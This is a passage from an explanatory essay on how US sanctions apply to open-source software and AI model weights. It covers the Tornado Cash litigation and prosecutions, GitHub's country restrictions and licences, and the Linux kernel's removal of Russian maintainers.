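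The company could instead fine-tune the model for banking in general and publish the new weights. The sanctioned bank's download would then look much like any other exchange of finished material. But if the company had secretly agreed to make the public version for the bank, the fine-tuning would still be a service to a sanctioned customer.

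## Can open-source code itself be sanctioned?

OFAC has put open-source code on the SDN List once. The code was part of Tornado Cash, a program that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC had exceeded its powers, because nobody could own, change or switch off the code. Most AI models have an identifiable owner, so the ruling would protect their users less.

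### How Tornado Cash worked

Ethereum, the network Tornado Cash ran on, keeps a public record of every payment. The record shows addresses rather than names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can see that person's other payments. In the appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett gives the example of someone who wants to move 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) privately. She sends it to a shared pool and receives a secret password, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Outsiders can see every deposit and withdrawal, but they can't tell which withdrawal was hers if many people are using the pool.

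The pools were smart contracts, programs stored on the network that run automatically when someone sends them the right input. A smart contract's creator can keep the power to change it or make it "immutable" by permanently giving up that power. Tornado Cash's developers launched it in 2019 and gave up control of the pools in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, even the developers could not alter the pools, remove them or keep anyone from using them.

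Other parts could still change. People who held a token called TORN could vote on some features through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Third parties called relayers handled withdrawals for a fee, and part of the fee usually went to TORN holders who had registered to vote. The government later argued that this income gave Tornado Cash an interest in the pools.

### The designation and GitHub's response

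OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) estimated that more than $7 billion had been laundered through it. The three thefts it named account for about $559 million of this, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team. OFAC listed the project's website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which were immutable. According to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), this was the first time OFAC had designated a software protocol that was not an entity.

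GitHub, which already restricted some accounts because of US sanctions, took down Tornado Cash's source code and suspended two contributors. Dutch authorities arrested a third man, the developer Alexey Pertsev, within days. The removal also affected Matthew Green, a professor who used the code to teach students about privacy technology, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation took up his case with OFAC. EFF (2023) complains that OFAC had not distinguished between the various things called Tornado Cash, so even GitHub, whose owner Microsoft has many lawyers, thought it had to remove everything.

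In September 2022 OFAC clarified what the sanctions prohibited. It said that, "absent additional facts", Americans could copy the source code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, but they could not use it to transact with Tornado Cash. Later that month GitHub restored the repositories as read-only, so people could study and copy the code but not contribute changes there.

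The guidance dealt with Green's problem, but as EFF points out, it covered the code as it stood and did not mention improving it or reusing parts of it in a different program. This left unclear whether a developer who fixed a fault in the published code would be doing ordinary research or providing a service to a blocked organisation.

In November OFAC replaced the designation with a new one that also cited support for North Korea's government. OFAC now described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO. However, in guidance quoted in WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated 'Tornado Cash person'*, OFAC said it had not sanctioned any of these people individually. *OFAC FAQ 1077*, a commentary on the guidance, notes that OFAC treated the deployed smart contracts as blocked property, but not the source code. An American could therefore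 read a program on GitHub but not run it on Ethereum.

### The first rulings favoured the government

Six Tornado Cash users sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. IEEPA lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash could not have an interest in them.

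In August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected all three arguments in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*. He found that the founders, developers and DAO were an association because they had worked together to develop and promote the service, including by advertising jobs and keeping a fund to pay contributors. He treated the pools as property because OFAC's definition includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever", and compared them to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin. He also found that the DAO had an interest in the pools because relayers handled about 84 percent of transactions, which brought the DAO a regular income.

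Pitman also rejected the users' free-speech claim that the sanctions discouraged people from publishing source code, which *Junger* had held to be protected. He answered that developers could still analyse the code and teach with it, and that they "simply cannot execute it" to make cryptocurrency transactions. This is close to the distinction the Second Circuit drew in *Corley* between what code communicates and what it makes a computer do.

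Judge T. Kent Wetherell of Florida ruled for the government that October in a separate suit by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency research and advocacy group. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reprints extracts in which he reasons that nobody has a First Amendment right to donate through a particular service. One plaintiff had weakened the First Amendment claim by mentioning the use of Tornado Cash in a "regular rotation of privacy tools".

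### Why the Fifth Circuit disagreed

On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman's decision. The users had not appealed their free speech claim, so the case depended on the meaning of "property" in IEEPA. Pitman had deferred to OFAC's definition. Willett, writing for all three judges, did not have to defer, because five months earlier the Supreme Court had held in *Loper Bright* that courts must interpret statutes for themselves.

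Willett found that "property" ordinarily means something a person can own, and that an owner can usually keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the immutable pools. Even under the sanctions, the pools kept working and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Since nobody could own the pools, they weren't property.

Treasury argued that the pools still fell within OFAC's longer definition. Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list, from mortgages to copyrights, is something people can own. He rejected the argument that the pools were contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and a pool's user deals only with software. A vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, but Tornado Cash's developers could do nothing to the pools. Willett considered the pools tools that people use to provide a service, rather than services themselves,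 which he took to involve human effort.

The ownership argument seems stronger than the services argument. People routinely describe automated systems as services, and if such systems didn't count as services, a company could easily evade OFAC's rules by removing its staff. But Willett didn't need the services argument, because if property must be ownable, code that nobody can own falls outside the statute whatever service it helps to provide.

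The ruling covers only the immutable contracts, so it doesn't mean that OFAC can never sanction code. Willett accepted that developers could disconnect the changeable contracts to comply with sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who build in a way to upgrade their contracts may bring them back within OFAC's reach. This is awkward for careful programmers, because being able to repair a program also gives them a form of control over it.

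The court also declined to decide whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools or was an entity that OFAC could sanction. Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) points out that the decision therefore left the designation of Tornado Cash itself in place. OFAC might still have been able to block the group's bank account, if it had one, but not the pools.

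#### The delisting

Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List in March 2025 and tried to have the Texas case dismissed as moot. The users wanted a judgment because OFAC could otherwise have listed the program again. Pitman, who now had to follow the Fifth Circuit, ruled in April that the designation had been unlawful. Keely (2025), in *Crypto Group, Treasury Drop 11th Circ. Tornado Cash Case*, cites that ruling and the delisting as background to the end of the Florida dispute. The Eleventh Circuit vacated Wetherell's decision on July 3, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

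The Fifth Circuit's opinion is therefore the only appeals court ruling on the question, and unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, it remains in force. It binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A court elsewhere could still adopt Pitman's original reasoning, and Congress could amend IEEPA to cover software that nobody owns, as Willett suggested it might.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

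The government also pursued the people who wrote the code. On August 23, 2023, six days after Pitman's first ruling, prosecutors in New York announced charges against two of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. The authorities arrested Storm, an American, and OFAC added Semenov, a Russian, to the SDN List individually. Ballard Spahr's *Complex Civil and Criminal Cases Converge* (2023) describes how the civil and criminal cases converged that month. Semenov remained on the list when OFAC removed Tornado Cash.

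Storm faced three conspiracy charges: money laundering, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and violating sanctions. Prosecutors presented him as having helped run and promote a business, not just written code. They alleged that he and his partners knew the Lazarus Group was using Tornado Cash in spring 2022 and kept the service going. Storm and his partners had added a filter to the website to block sanctioned addresses, but according to the indictment they knew users could easily get around it.

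The Fifth Circuit's ruling did little to weaken the sanctions charge. The alleged dealings took place before OFAC listed Tornado Cash, and the blocked property was the Lazarus Group's stolen currency, which people can own and transfer. Even if a program can't be sanctioned, someone who knowingly uses it to move a sanctioned group's money may still be committing a crime.

An April 2025 memorandum by Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche called for an end to "regulation by prosecution" of the cryptocurrency industry, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. Justice Department prosecutors then narrowed the case slightly before the trial. They dropped the allegation that Storm should have registered the business with the Treasury, but kept the allegation that he had conspired to transmit money he knew came from crime.

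On August 6, 2025, a Manhattan jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. In September, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. At the end of 2025, the judge had not ruled on his request or sentenced him, and prosecutors could still seek a new trial on the other two charges.

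In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. The Dutch judges reached almost the opposite conclusion from Willett about the developers' loss of control. They considered the founders responsible for how the pools worked because the founders had chosen to build them without any means of stopping abuse. The two positions are compatible, since Willett was deciding whether the pools were property and the Dutch court was judging Pertsev's conduct. But a developer who gives up control of a program to put it beyond sanctions may be creating evidence that prosecutors can use against them.

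### Are released model weights property?

Nobody has yet asked a court to apply *Van Loon* to an AI model, but sanctions of the kind threatened against Moonshot AI would raise the question directly. OFAC could easily show that such a company is an entity. The harder question would be whether an American who runs weights the company released before the sanctions is dealing in its property.

Released weights resemble Tornado Cash's immutable pools in that, once people have copied them, the developer can't delete or change the copies or stop anyone from running them. This matters if the test is whether anyone has practical control, because the developer has no more control over a downloaded copy than Tornado Cash's developers have over the pools.

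But developers usually release weights under their own names, with a licence in which they claim copyright and set conditions. OFAC's definition of property includes copyrights, and Willett accepted that people can own them even though they are intangible. In *Van Loon*, Treasury only compared the pools to copyrighted works, and the court added that Treasury had raised the comparison too late. In a case about weights, OFAC could argue from the start that the developer still owns a copyright in every copy.

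The main weakness in that argument is that US copyright law protects works by human authors, and a training program sets the values of the weights. If copyright doesn't cover them, OFAC could rely on the licence as a contract instead. That would work better against someone who accepted the terms on the developer's website than against someone who got the file from a friend and agreed to nothing. A permissive licence also weakens the developer's claim, because a company that has let everyone copy, alter and sell its model has kept very little power to exclude anyone.

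The closest AI equivalent to an immutable pool would be weights in which the developer had permanently given up every right, which few developers do. A court could reasonably find that a sanctioned company still has an interest in the weights of an ordinary open-weight model it released, particularly if users' software keeps fetching updates from the company's account.

Users would then have to rely on IEEPA's informational materials exemption, which can protect an exchange even when a sanctioned person owns the material, as with Iranian films. A user with a finished copy could therefore argue that the weights aren't the company's property or, failing that, that they are exempt information.

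## What happened when code platforms applied sanctions?

American code platforms have usually kept public code available in embargoed countries while cutting off private storage and paid services. Their mistakes have included freezing a whole project and erasing the records of other people's work. No published OFAC or BIS penalty is known to involve a platform that hosted open code, so the platforms have had to judge for themselves what the law requires.

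### SourceForge blocks five countries

In January 2010 SourceForge, then a leading host of open-source projects, began blocking visitors from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It identified them by their IP addresses, which roughly indicate a device's location. SourceForge said on its blog that its terms had barred these users since 2003 and that violations could bring fines and imprisonment. Google's code repository had similar terms, according to The Register's *SourceForge bars 5 nations from open source downloads* (2010).

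To explain why it excluded everyone in five countries, SourceForge cited the Entity List and another Commerce Department list, which name particular people and organisations rather than whole countries. Export controls were a weak reason to block public code, because even publishers of encryption source code had not had to screen downloads since 2000. The OFAC embargoes were a better reason, although the Berman Amendment may have protected finished code from those too.

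SourceForge's blanket block lasted about two weeks. After angry protests from users, SourceForge lifted it and gave the projects on its site more say over the restrictions, as Global Voices' *SourceForge Removes Blanket Block* (2010) describes.

### GitHub's restrictions of July 2019

In July 2019, GitHub cut off paid accounts and private repositories, which only invited people can see, for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, but public repositories stayed open. GeekWire reported that GitHub also restricted users in Cuba and North Korea, and that developers in the sanctioned places lost access to GitHub Marketplace, its shop for programming tools.

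GitHub explained in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that it had to withhold even some services it normally offered for free. It said that while other companies had chosen to block sanctioned countries entirely, it was trying to keep open-source projects available to as many people as possible.

The distinction fits the informational materials exemption fairly well, since public repositories mostly hold finished code. But people also use them to write new code together, which the exemption doesn't clearly protect. GitHub describes access to public repositories as support for "personal communications", which is close to the wording of both IEEPA's separate protection for personal messages and OFAC's general licences for communication tools.

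#### Who lost access

GitHub judged users' locations from evidence such as IP addresses and payment history. A developer in Iran who blogs as hamed had used the site since 2012. He moved all his work there in January 2019, when GitHub made unlimited private repositories free. He wrote that GitHub later blocked his account without warning him or giving him a chance to download a backup. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* also reports that users received little or no notice.

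Hamed accused GitHub of restricting people based on nationality. GitHub denied this and said it restricted people it understood to be located or resident in sanctioned places. Some well-known complaints came from people who did live in those places, including Anatoliy Kashkin, a developer in Crimea whose case Silicon Republic covered in *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019). It is unclear how many people GitHub flagged by mistake.

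GitHub could be wrong about where a user lived. An Iranian living in Berlin might log in from Tehran while visiting her parents, and an old payment might show only where someone used to live. GitHub let people appeal by sending proof of where they were. Its policy still warns that travel in a sanctioned region may affect an account until the user leaves.

GitHub also believed the law barred it from letting restricted users download or delete the contents of their private repositories. It let people with free individual accounts recover their code only by making those repositories public, which they could not reverse.

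### The licence for Iran

On January 5, 2021, GitHub announced that OFAC had given it a licence to serve developers in Iran. According to GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021), the licence covered private and public services, free and paid, for individuals and organisations. GitHub said getting the licence took more than two years, so the company must have started before it imposed the July 2019 restrictions.

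GitHub argued that letting people collaborate on code supported America's own policy of promoting free speech and the free flow of information. *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), from the Center for Human Rights in Iran, explains that Iranians who lose access to foreign services have to rely on domestic ones that the state can monitor and censor, which puts dissidents especially at risk.

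The licence did not settle whether GitHub had needed to restrict Iranian users, because OFAC can license an activity without saying whether it was already exempt. It also covered only GitHub, so another host would have to apply for its own, and a small one might not be able to pay lawyers for two years. Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021) reports that GitHub was still seeking similar licences for Crimea and Syria.

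### Did Iranian developers stay on GitHub?

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024), the main study of GitHub's restrictions, uses 156,493 user profiles and about 41 million recorded activities from 2008 to 2022. It compares four places under the restrictions with Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong, where GitHub had no such restrictions. It relies mainly on the location that users gave in their profiles.

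For each place, Fan and colleagues calculated the average percentage change in users' yearly contributions.

| Place | Users | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iran | 26,333 | 40.7 | 152.3 | 260.4 | 689.9 | 857.2 |
| Crimea | 200 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 625.0 | 21.5 | 1,364.4 |
| Cuba | 1,711 | 150.0 | 141.0 | 638.5 | 568.9 | 778.6 |
| Syria | 1,456 | 45.2 | 35.5 | 67.4 | 338.7 | 723.5 |
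| Russia | 77,896 | 148.0 | 266.7 | 438.9 | 620.4 | 700.2 |
| Greece | 17,047 | 130.7 | 189.6 | 348.7 | 615.2 | 508.1 |
| Kenya | 17,409 | 190.3 | 341.1 | 509.4 | 708.8 | 2,267.4 |
| Hong Kong | 14,441 | 162.9 | 216.0 | 376.7 | 571.7 | 624.0 |

The figures for Crimea, Cuba and Syria fell in 2019, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the restrictions. Iran's figure rose that year and again in 2020, when GitHub's restrictions were in force all year. Iran was below all four comparison places from 2018 to 2020, then passed three of them in 2021, the year of the licence. This is weak evidence that the licence helped.

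These averages are easy to distort. A user who goes from one contribution to 21 counts as a 2,000 percent increase, and the figures for Crimea, based on 200 users, vary sharply from year to year. Annual totals also can't show what happened immediately after July 2019.

Fan and colleagues followed 5,743 Iranian developers who had joined by the end of 2019. Of these, 3,748 contributed during the restrictions and continued afterwards. Another 1,947, or 34 percent, stopped during the restrictions, and about 96 percent of them later returned.

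The 96 percent figure is an unreliable return rate. Before counting, Fan and colleagues removed everyone who had made no contributions in 2022 or had closed their account or made it private, so the sample would have missed most people who had left for good. It could also have missed developers who hid an Iranian location to avoid the restrictions.

The figure of 3,748 shows that several thousand Iranians remained active, but not that they got around the sanctions. Fan and colleagues write that it is unclear how these developers bypassed the restrictions, but many may have had nothing to bypass, because GitHub had left public repositories open to them. The study can't show how many private projects they abandoned, or why other developers became inactive.

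### Sanctioned Russian banks

On April 6, 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, OFAC fully blocked Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank, and Alfa-Bank, its largest private bank. The new listings included 42 Sberbank subsidiaries and six Alfa-Bank subsidiaries, according to Willkie's *US issues new Russia-related sanctions, general licenses and a new EO* (2022).

A week later, GitHub began suspending accounts linked to sanctioned companies. BleepingComputer's *GitHub suspends accounts of Russian devs at sanctioned companies* names Sberbank Technology, Sberbank AI Lab and the Alfa Bank Laboratory among them. GitHub disabled their code repositories, then removed them. Individual developers also reported losing their accounts, some because they had once worked for a sanctioned company.

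GitHub had good reason to stop providing accounts to blocked banks, but less reason to remove finished public code, which the informational materials exemption may have protected. It could have left the AI laboratory's code online for people to read and copy, as it did with Tornado Cash's code that September after OFAC issued guidance.

The case for suspending individuals was weaker still. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends a bank's sanctions to companies it owns, but not to its staff. GitHub may have found it hard to tell whether a Sberbank programmer was contributing for the bank or in her spare time, but that can't explain why it suspended someone who had already left the bank.

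#### The damage to other projects

Squires (2022), in *GitHub suspending Russian accounts*, writes about Quick and Nimble, two projects he maintained for Apple developers. While preparing release notes, he noticed that some contributors had vanished, along with their comments, bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). One missing pull request had fixed a critical bug.

The merged code was still there, but the discussion that explained it was gone. When another maintainer tried to fix a bug that some of this code had introduced, she couldn't tell what its author had intended. Pull requests still under review had disappeared completely.

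GitHub director Martin Woodward later told Squires that the company had built its only suspension tool for spammers and other malicious users, whose activity it usually wanted to erase. By April 21 GitHub had restored the missing records and user profiles. Squires argued that it should have frozen the accounts from the start and left the users' past work in place. That would have stopped further dealings with the suspended users without penalising everyone who had worked with them.

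### Organic Maps

In March 2025 GitHub froze all the repositories of Organic Maps, an open-source navigation app with millions of users, and blocked its administrators. People could still read the code, but they could not report bugs or propose changes there.

The cause of GitHub's block on the Organic Maps account is disputed. In the *Open Letter to Organic Maps Shareholders* (2025), community contributors wrote that one of the project's leaders had removed the other two as owners of the account and made a community contributor an owner instead. They believed this had triggered an automatic sanctions check, but Crane (2025), in *CoMaps emerges as an Organic Maps fork*, notes that they gave no source for this claim. A commenter quoted in Tea's *Organic Maps migrates to Forgejo due to GitHub account blocked by Microsoft* shared the project's own statement, which offered another explanation.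 It said that GitHub had provided no details and that one contributor had mentioned visiting disputed areas long before.

Both explanations could be right. GitHub restricts an organisation if its "key individuals or membership" have sufficient ties to a sanctioned place, and a change of owners changes who those individuals are. An automatic check might then have flagged an old login from a sanctioned region. If so, GitHub stopped work on an entire project because of one person's past travel.

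After waiting two weeks for GitHub to decide its appeal, Organic Maps moved to its own server running Forgejo, an open-source alternative. *What happened to the Organic Maps Github?*, a discussion among OpenStreetMap users, describes the effects of the move. Issue numbers stayed the same, so volunteers could repair many of the broken links. But images and videos in bug reports were lost, as were users' subscriptions to issues. GitHub's separate discussion pages had no equivalent on the new site.

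The project has since returned to GitHub, where it can reach many potential contributors and doesn't have to run its own servers. Copying code to another host takes minutes, but a project can't bring along the people who look for projects on GitHub.

### What have regulators punished?

The most relevant penalty involved Microsoft, which has owned GitHub since 2018. In 2023 it agreed to pay OFAC $2,980,265.86 to settle 1,339 apparent violations, or roughly $2,200 each. According to OFAC, Microsoft had sold software licences, activated them or provided related services to blocked persons and to users in Cuba, Iran, Syria, Russia and Crimea between July 2012 and April 2019.

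BIS imposed a further penalty of $624,013 on Microsoft but credited $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement, bringing the combined total to $3,327,896.86. On seven occasions in 2016 and 2017, according to the BIS case, employees of Microsoft Russia arranged software licences for two customers on the Entity List. Lewis Brisbois' *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3 Million To Resolve Alleged Violations* identifies them as a Russian state institution involved in building the bridge to Crimea and United Shipbuilding Corporation, which develops warships. The employees placed orders in the names of unlisted companies or added licences to the agreements of unlisted affiliates.

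These sales had little in common with hosting a public repository, because Microsoft was selling commercial software to identifiable customers and some of its employees had disguised who would receive it. But the settlement shows that OFAC may treat activating software from an American server as a violation, which matters to hosts that sell private storage or computing time.

The lack of a known penalty for hosting open code is harder to interpret. OFAC may think the law allows such hosting, or it may have had no reason to act because platforms had already restricted the riskier services. The platforms acted because they risked a penalty, not because hosting had been ruled unlawful. GitHub acknowledged in 2019 that sanctions on digital services raised new legal questions and involved "some uncertainty".

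### What hosts allow today

GitHub now treats embargoed places quite differently from one another.

| User | What GitHub offers |
|---|---|
| Developer in Iran | Public and private cloud services, free and paid, under the OFAC licence |
| Developer in Cuba | Free and paid cloud services, generally |
| Developer in Syria | Private and paid services again, since September 2025 |
| Developer in Crimea or the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk | Public repositories and limited free services, for personal communications only |
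| Developer in North Korea | No services |
| SDN or other blocked party, anywhere | Access that GitHub may restrict, even to public repositories |

Even permitted users may face other obstacles. Payment processors may refuse payments from Iran. GitHub's policy also lists Iran and Cuba among the places where it may not supply Copilot, its AI programming assistant, without authorisation.

When sanctions end, access doesn't automatically return. GitHub announced the Syrian change about two months after President Trump replaced the country-wide sanctions, once the government had also relaxed export controls. On the forum of GitLab, a rival platform, a user complained in *Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria* that restrictions continued there after OFAC had removed its Syria regulations. Fedora, an open-source operating system project, took months to readmit Syrians, though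 changing the firewall took seconds, according to Fedora Magazine's *Mrhbaan Syria! Fedora now available in Syria*.

GitHub's lists of restricted destinations are not entirely consistent. Its policy still lists Syria as off limits for Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines, but not for Copilot.

American model hosts such as Hugging Face are subject to the same sanctions, but GitHub's licence for Iran doesn't cover them. To offer a university in Tehran private storage or paid computing time, a host needs its own licence or a general licence that covers the service.

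Hosts can legally carry public weights uploaded by a company that is on the Entity List but not the SDN List. They can still ban such companies in their terms of service, so developers at those companies can't assume that a host will accept a lawful upload.

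## How have foundations and conferences treated sanctioned participants?

Foundations and conferences have often excluded more people than the law clearly required, then narrowed the exclusion after protests. The Linux kernel project removed 11 developers in October 2024 and soon reinstated at least one. IEEE withdrew a rule affecting Chinese participants within about a week in 2019, and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, did the same in 2026. Sanctions are harder for these organisations to handle than for code platforms, which can limit themselves to hosting finished files, because maintainers and reviewers have to respond to the people who send them work.

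### The Linux kernel's Russian maintainers

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, including those that train AI models. A file called MAINTAINERS lists the people who look after each part of the kernel. They review other programmers' changes and pass the good ones up to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say.

On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer employed by the Linux Foundation, wrote a patch deleting 11 people from the file. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said the 11 could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". According to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*, the patch reached Torvalds two days later among other updates, without the usual review by other developers. The 11 lost their official positions but could still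 propose changes to the code.

Uytterhoeven (2024), another kernel maintainer, called the explanation "very vague" and warned that it made further abuse possible. He also pointed out that the patch had deleted some entries completely, including the mailing lists to which programmers should send changes, when it could have removed only the names. Shubin (2024), a Russian maintainer who was not removed, objected that Kroah-Hartman hadn't even moved the 11 to the file that credits past contributors.

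Linus Torvalds confirmed that the Russian maintainers were removed because of sanctions. He dismissed many of the complaints as the work of Russian trolls and asked whether people expected him, a Finn, to support Russian aggression (Tyson, in *Linus Torvalds slams supporters of delisted Russian driver maintainers as ‘trolls’*). His response didn't specify which sanctions applied to the removed developers or what documents they needed.

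#### The legal explanation

One of the 11, Serge Semin, wrote a farewell message to the mailing list on October 24. Bottomley (2024), a long-standing kernel developer, replied with an apology and a summary of the project's legal advice, which was that developers could not be in the MAINTAINERS file if their employer was on the SDN List, subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or owned or controlled by a listed company. Semin's employer was on the list. The "documentation" Kroah-Hartman wanted was evidence that a developer's employer was not listed. Bottomley hoped that removing the names would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project wouldn't also have to remove existing code.

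Another developer then asked about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which appears in OFAC's search tool under a different programme. That programme restricts Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies but doesn't block the companies' property. Bottomley answered that the lawyers were still working on the details and that his own rule of thumb was "not on the SDN list, not a problem", and Huawei's maintainers stayed.

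heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* concluded from Bottomley's explanation that the project had not placed Russians under general suspicion. This is too generous. On the news site LWN, kirr (2024), in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed*, showed that the patch had removed every maintainer and reviewer with a Russian e-mail address. Some plausibly worked for sanctioned companies, such as a programmer with an address at SberDevices, a subsidiary of Sberbank. But others used mail.ru, a popular e-mail service, or an address at Moscow State University, and one used a personal domain. Semin was the only one removed who had a non-Russian address.

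By early November the project had reinstated one of the 11, Abylay Ospan. It had apparently chosen whom to remove by e-mail address, then left them to prove that they didn't work for anyone on the sanctions list. This is a quick way to reduce legal risk, but an e-mail address doesn't establish who someone works for.

Some maintainers had already become wary of sanctioned companies. In March 2023, one told a contributor that "we don't feel comfortable accepting patches" from his organisation or for its hardware. In a thread that Kichukov (2024) later joined, Mikhail Novosyolov wrote that Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip designer, had stopped contributing after such a refusal, although it had also fixed bugs unrelated to its own chips. He expected Chinese and other developers to now wonder whether they were next.

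#### The Software Freedom Conservancy's objection

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that supports free-software projects, thought the removals were defensible but unnecessary. Many people had blamed them on Executive Order 14071, which the government had recently extended to software development and other IT services. In the Conservancy's analysis, *Linux banned Russian contributors*, Sanders (2024) points out that the order stops Americans from providing such services to people in Russia, whereas a Russian who sends in code is providing something to an American project.

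He concludes that none of the sanctions on Russia prevents Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, the kernel's licence. He also doubts that refusing good code weakens Russia's war effort. The Conservancy did not ask its own projects to follow Linux's example.

His argument works well for an ordinary programmer in Russia, which isn't under a comprehensive embargo. It is weaker for someone who contributes on behalf of an SDN. Sanctions on an SDN generally bar Americans from receiving goods and services from it as well as supplying them to it, so they can cover contributions the SDN makes to a project. The project would have to rely on the informational materials exemption, which probably doesn't cover the advice that a maintainer employed by an SDN would constantly exchange with Americans.

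### The Linux Foundation's guidance

In December 2024, Uytterhoeven was still waiting for a public legal statement, a written process and an apology to anyone removed in error (posting as geert, 2024, *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*). Organisers had apparently explained the reasons at a maintainers' meeting in Vienna three months earlier, but only invited developers could attend.

In guidance published on January 29, 2025, the Linux Foundation advised that a project may usually accept an unsolicited patch, even from an SDN. If an SDN's programmer sends an unrequested fix for a memory bug, the maintainers may judge it on its merits, alter it and add it to their code. They should not discuss it with the programmer or suggest improvements, because this could amount to a service to the SDN.

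A maintainer who notices a mistake in such a patch must therefore correct it herself or reject it. This may be manageable for a two-line bug fix, but it would be much harder if the patch changed how a model was trained and she needed to ask the author which experiments he had run. The guidance also doesn't say whether a project may let its automatic tests send their results to the author, which could help him improve the patch even if no human replied.

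The Linux Foundation also warns against accepting some unsolicited code. If an SDN contributes a driver that makes a processor it designed work with a project's software, accepting the driver would probably cause a problem because it would directly benefit the SDN's product. The same advice would apply to a patch that let an AI framework run on a sanctioned company's chips. This advice seems stricter than the informational materials exemption, which doesn't depend on whether finished material is useful to its author. But a project that accepts a driver normally has to maintain it, and that continuing work looks more like a service.

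An SDN can't avoid the restriction by sending a patch through someone else. The Linux Foundation describes a common pattern in which a project refuses an SDN's contribution and then receives nearly the same code from another account. It advises projects to treat the second submission like the first. An SDN also can't pay a programmer in an unsanctioned country to submit its driver.

Many projects ask contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement, which gives the project rights to use their code. The guidance says projects can't make these agreements with SDNs, because OFAC's prohibitions cover contracts and intellectual property. Some projects may therefore be unable to accept a patch that the kernel could take, since the kernel doesn't require such an agreement.

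These limits don't apply to a company that is only on the Entity List. The Linux Foundation also warns that OFAC's search tool includes lists that don't carry the SDN restrictions, so maintainers need to check the column that names the list. A year later, NeurIPS failed to distinguish such lists from the SDN list.

### Moving abroad and working on standards

Bottomley had explained that the kernel could not ignore US law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. The foundation that governs RISC-V had already tried to reduce its own dependence on the country. RISC-V is an open specification of the instructions a processor understands, which anyone may use to design a chip. In November 2019 the foundation announced that it would move from the United States to Switzerland, where it incorporated in March 2020. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told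 Reuters that members outside the United States would be more comfortable if the foundation were not American.

Moving to Switzerland gave the RISC-V foundation more freedom, because a Swiss association isn't a US person. Its American members and employees must still obey US sanctions wherever it is registered, and US export controls still apply to unpublished American technology that members share. In October 2023 Representative Michael McCaul proposed that Americans should need an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Such a rule could disrupt the project even if it didn't apply to the Swiss association.

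BIS has partly dealt with a related problem in standards bodies, where competing companies agree on common technical rules, such as how phones connect to a network. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss unpublished proposals in meetings with its engineers. Some held back, which risked giving Huawei more influence over the resulting standards.

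In June 2020 BIS let companies release certain less sensitive technology to Huawei without a licence when they were working on a standard. In September 2022 it extended this permission to every organisation on the Entity List and added some software, including certain encryption software. It revised the definition of standards work again in July 2024. The permission covers only work on standards that are intended for publication.

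An open AI project could use these rules if its members were agreeing on, say, a common file format for model weights. The rules usually don't cover writing the code for a model, even if Chinese and American companies do it together. They also don't help with SDNs, because BIS can't waive OFAC's sanctions.

### Huawei's reviewers and the NeurIPS handbook

Huawei's listing also affected IEEE, which in 2003 and 2004 had fought OFAC over editing Iranian papers. In late May 2019, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. They could still submit papers and attend meetings. The concern was that reviewers see unpublished research, which might contain technology subject to the EAR.

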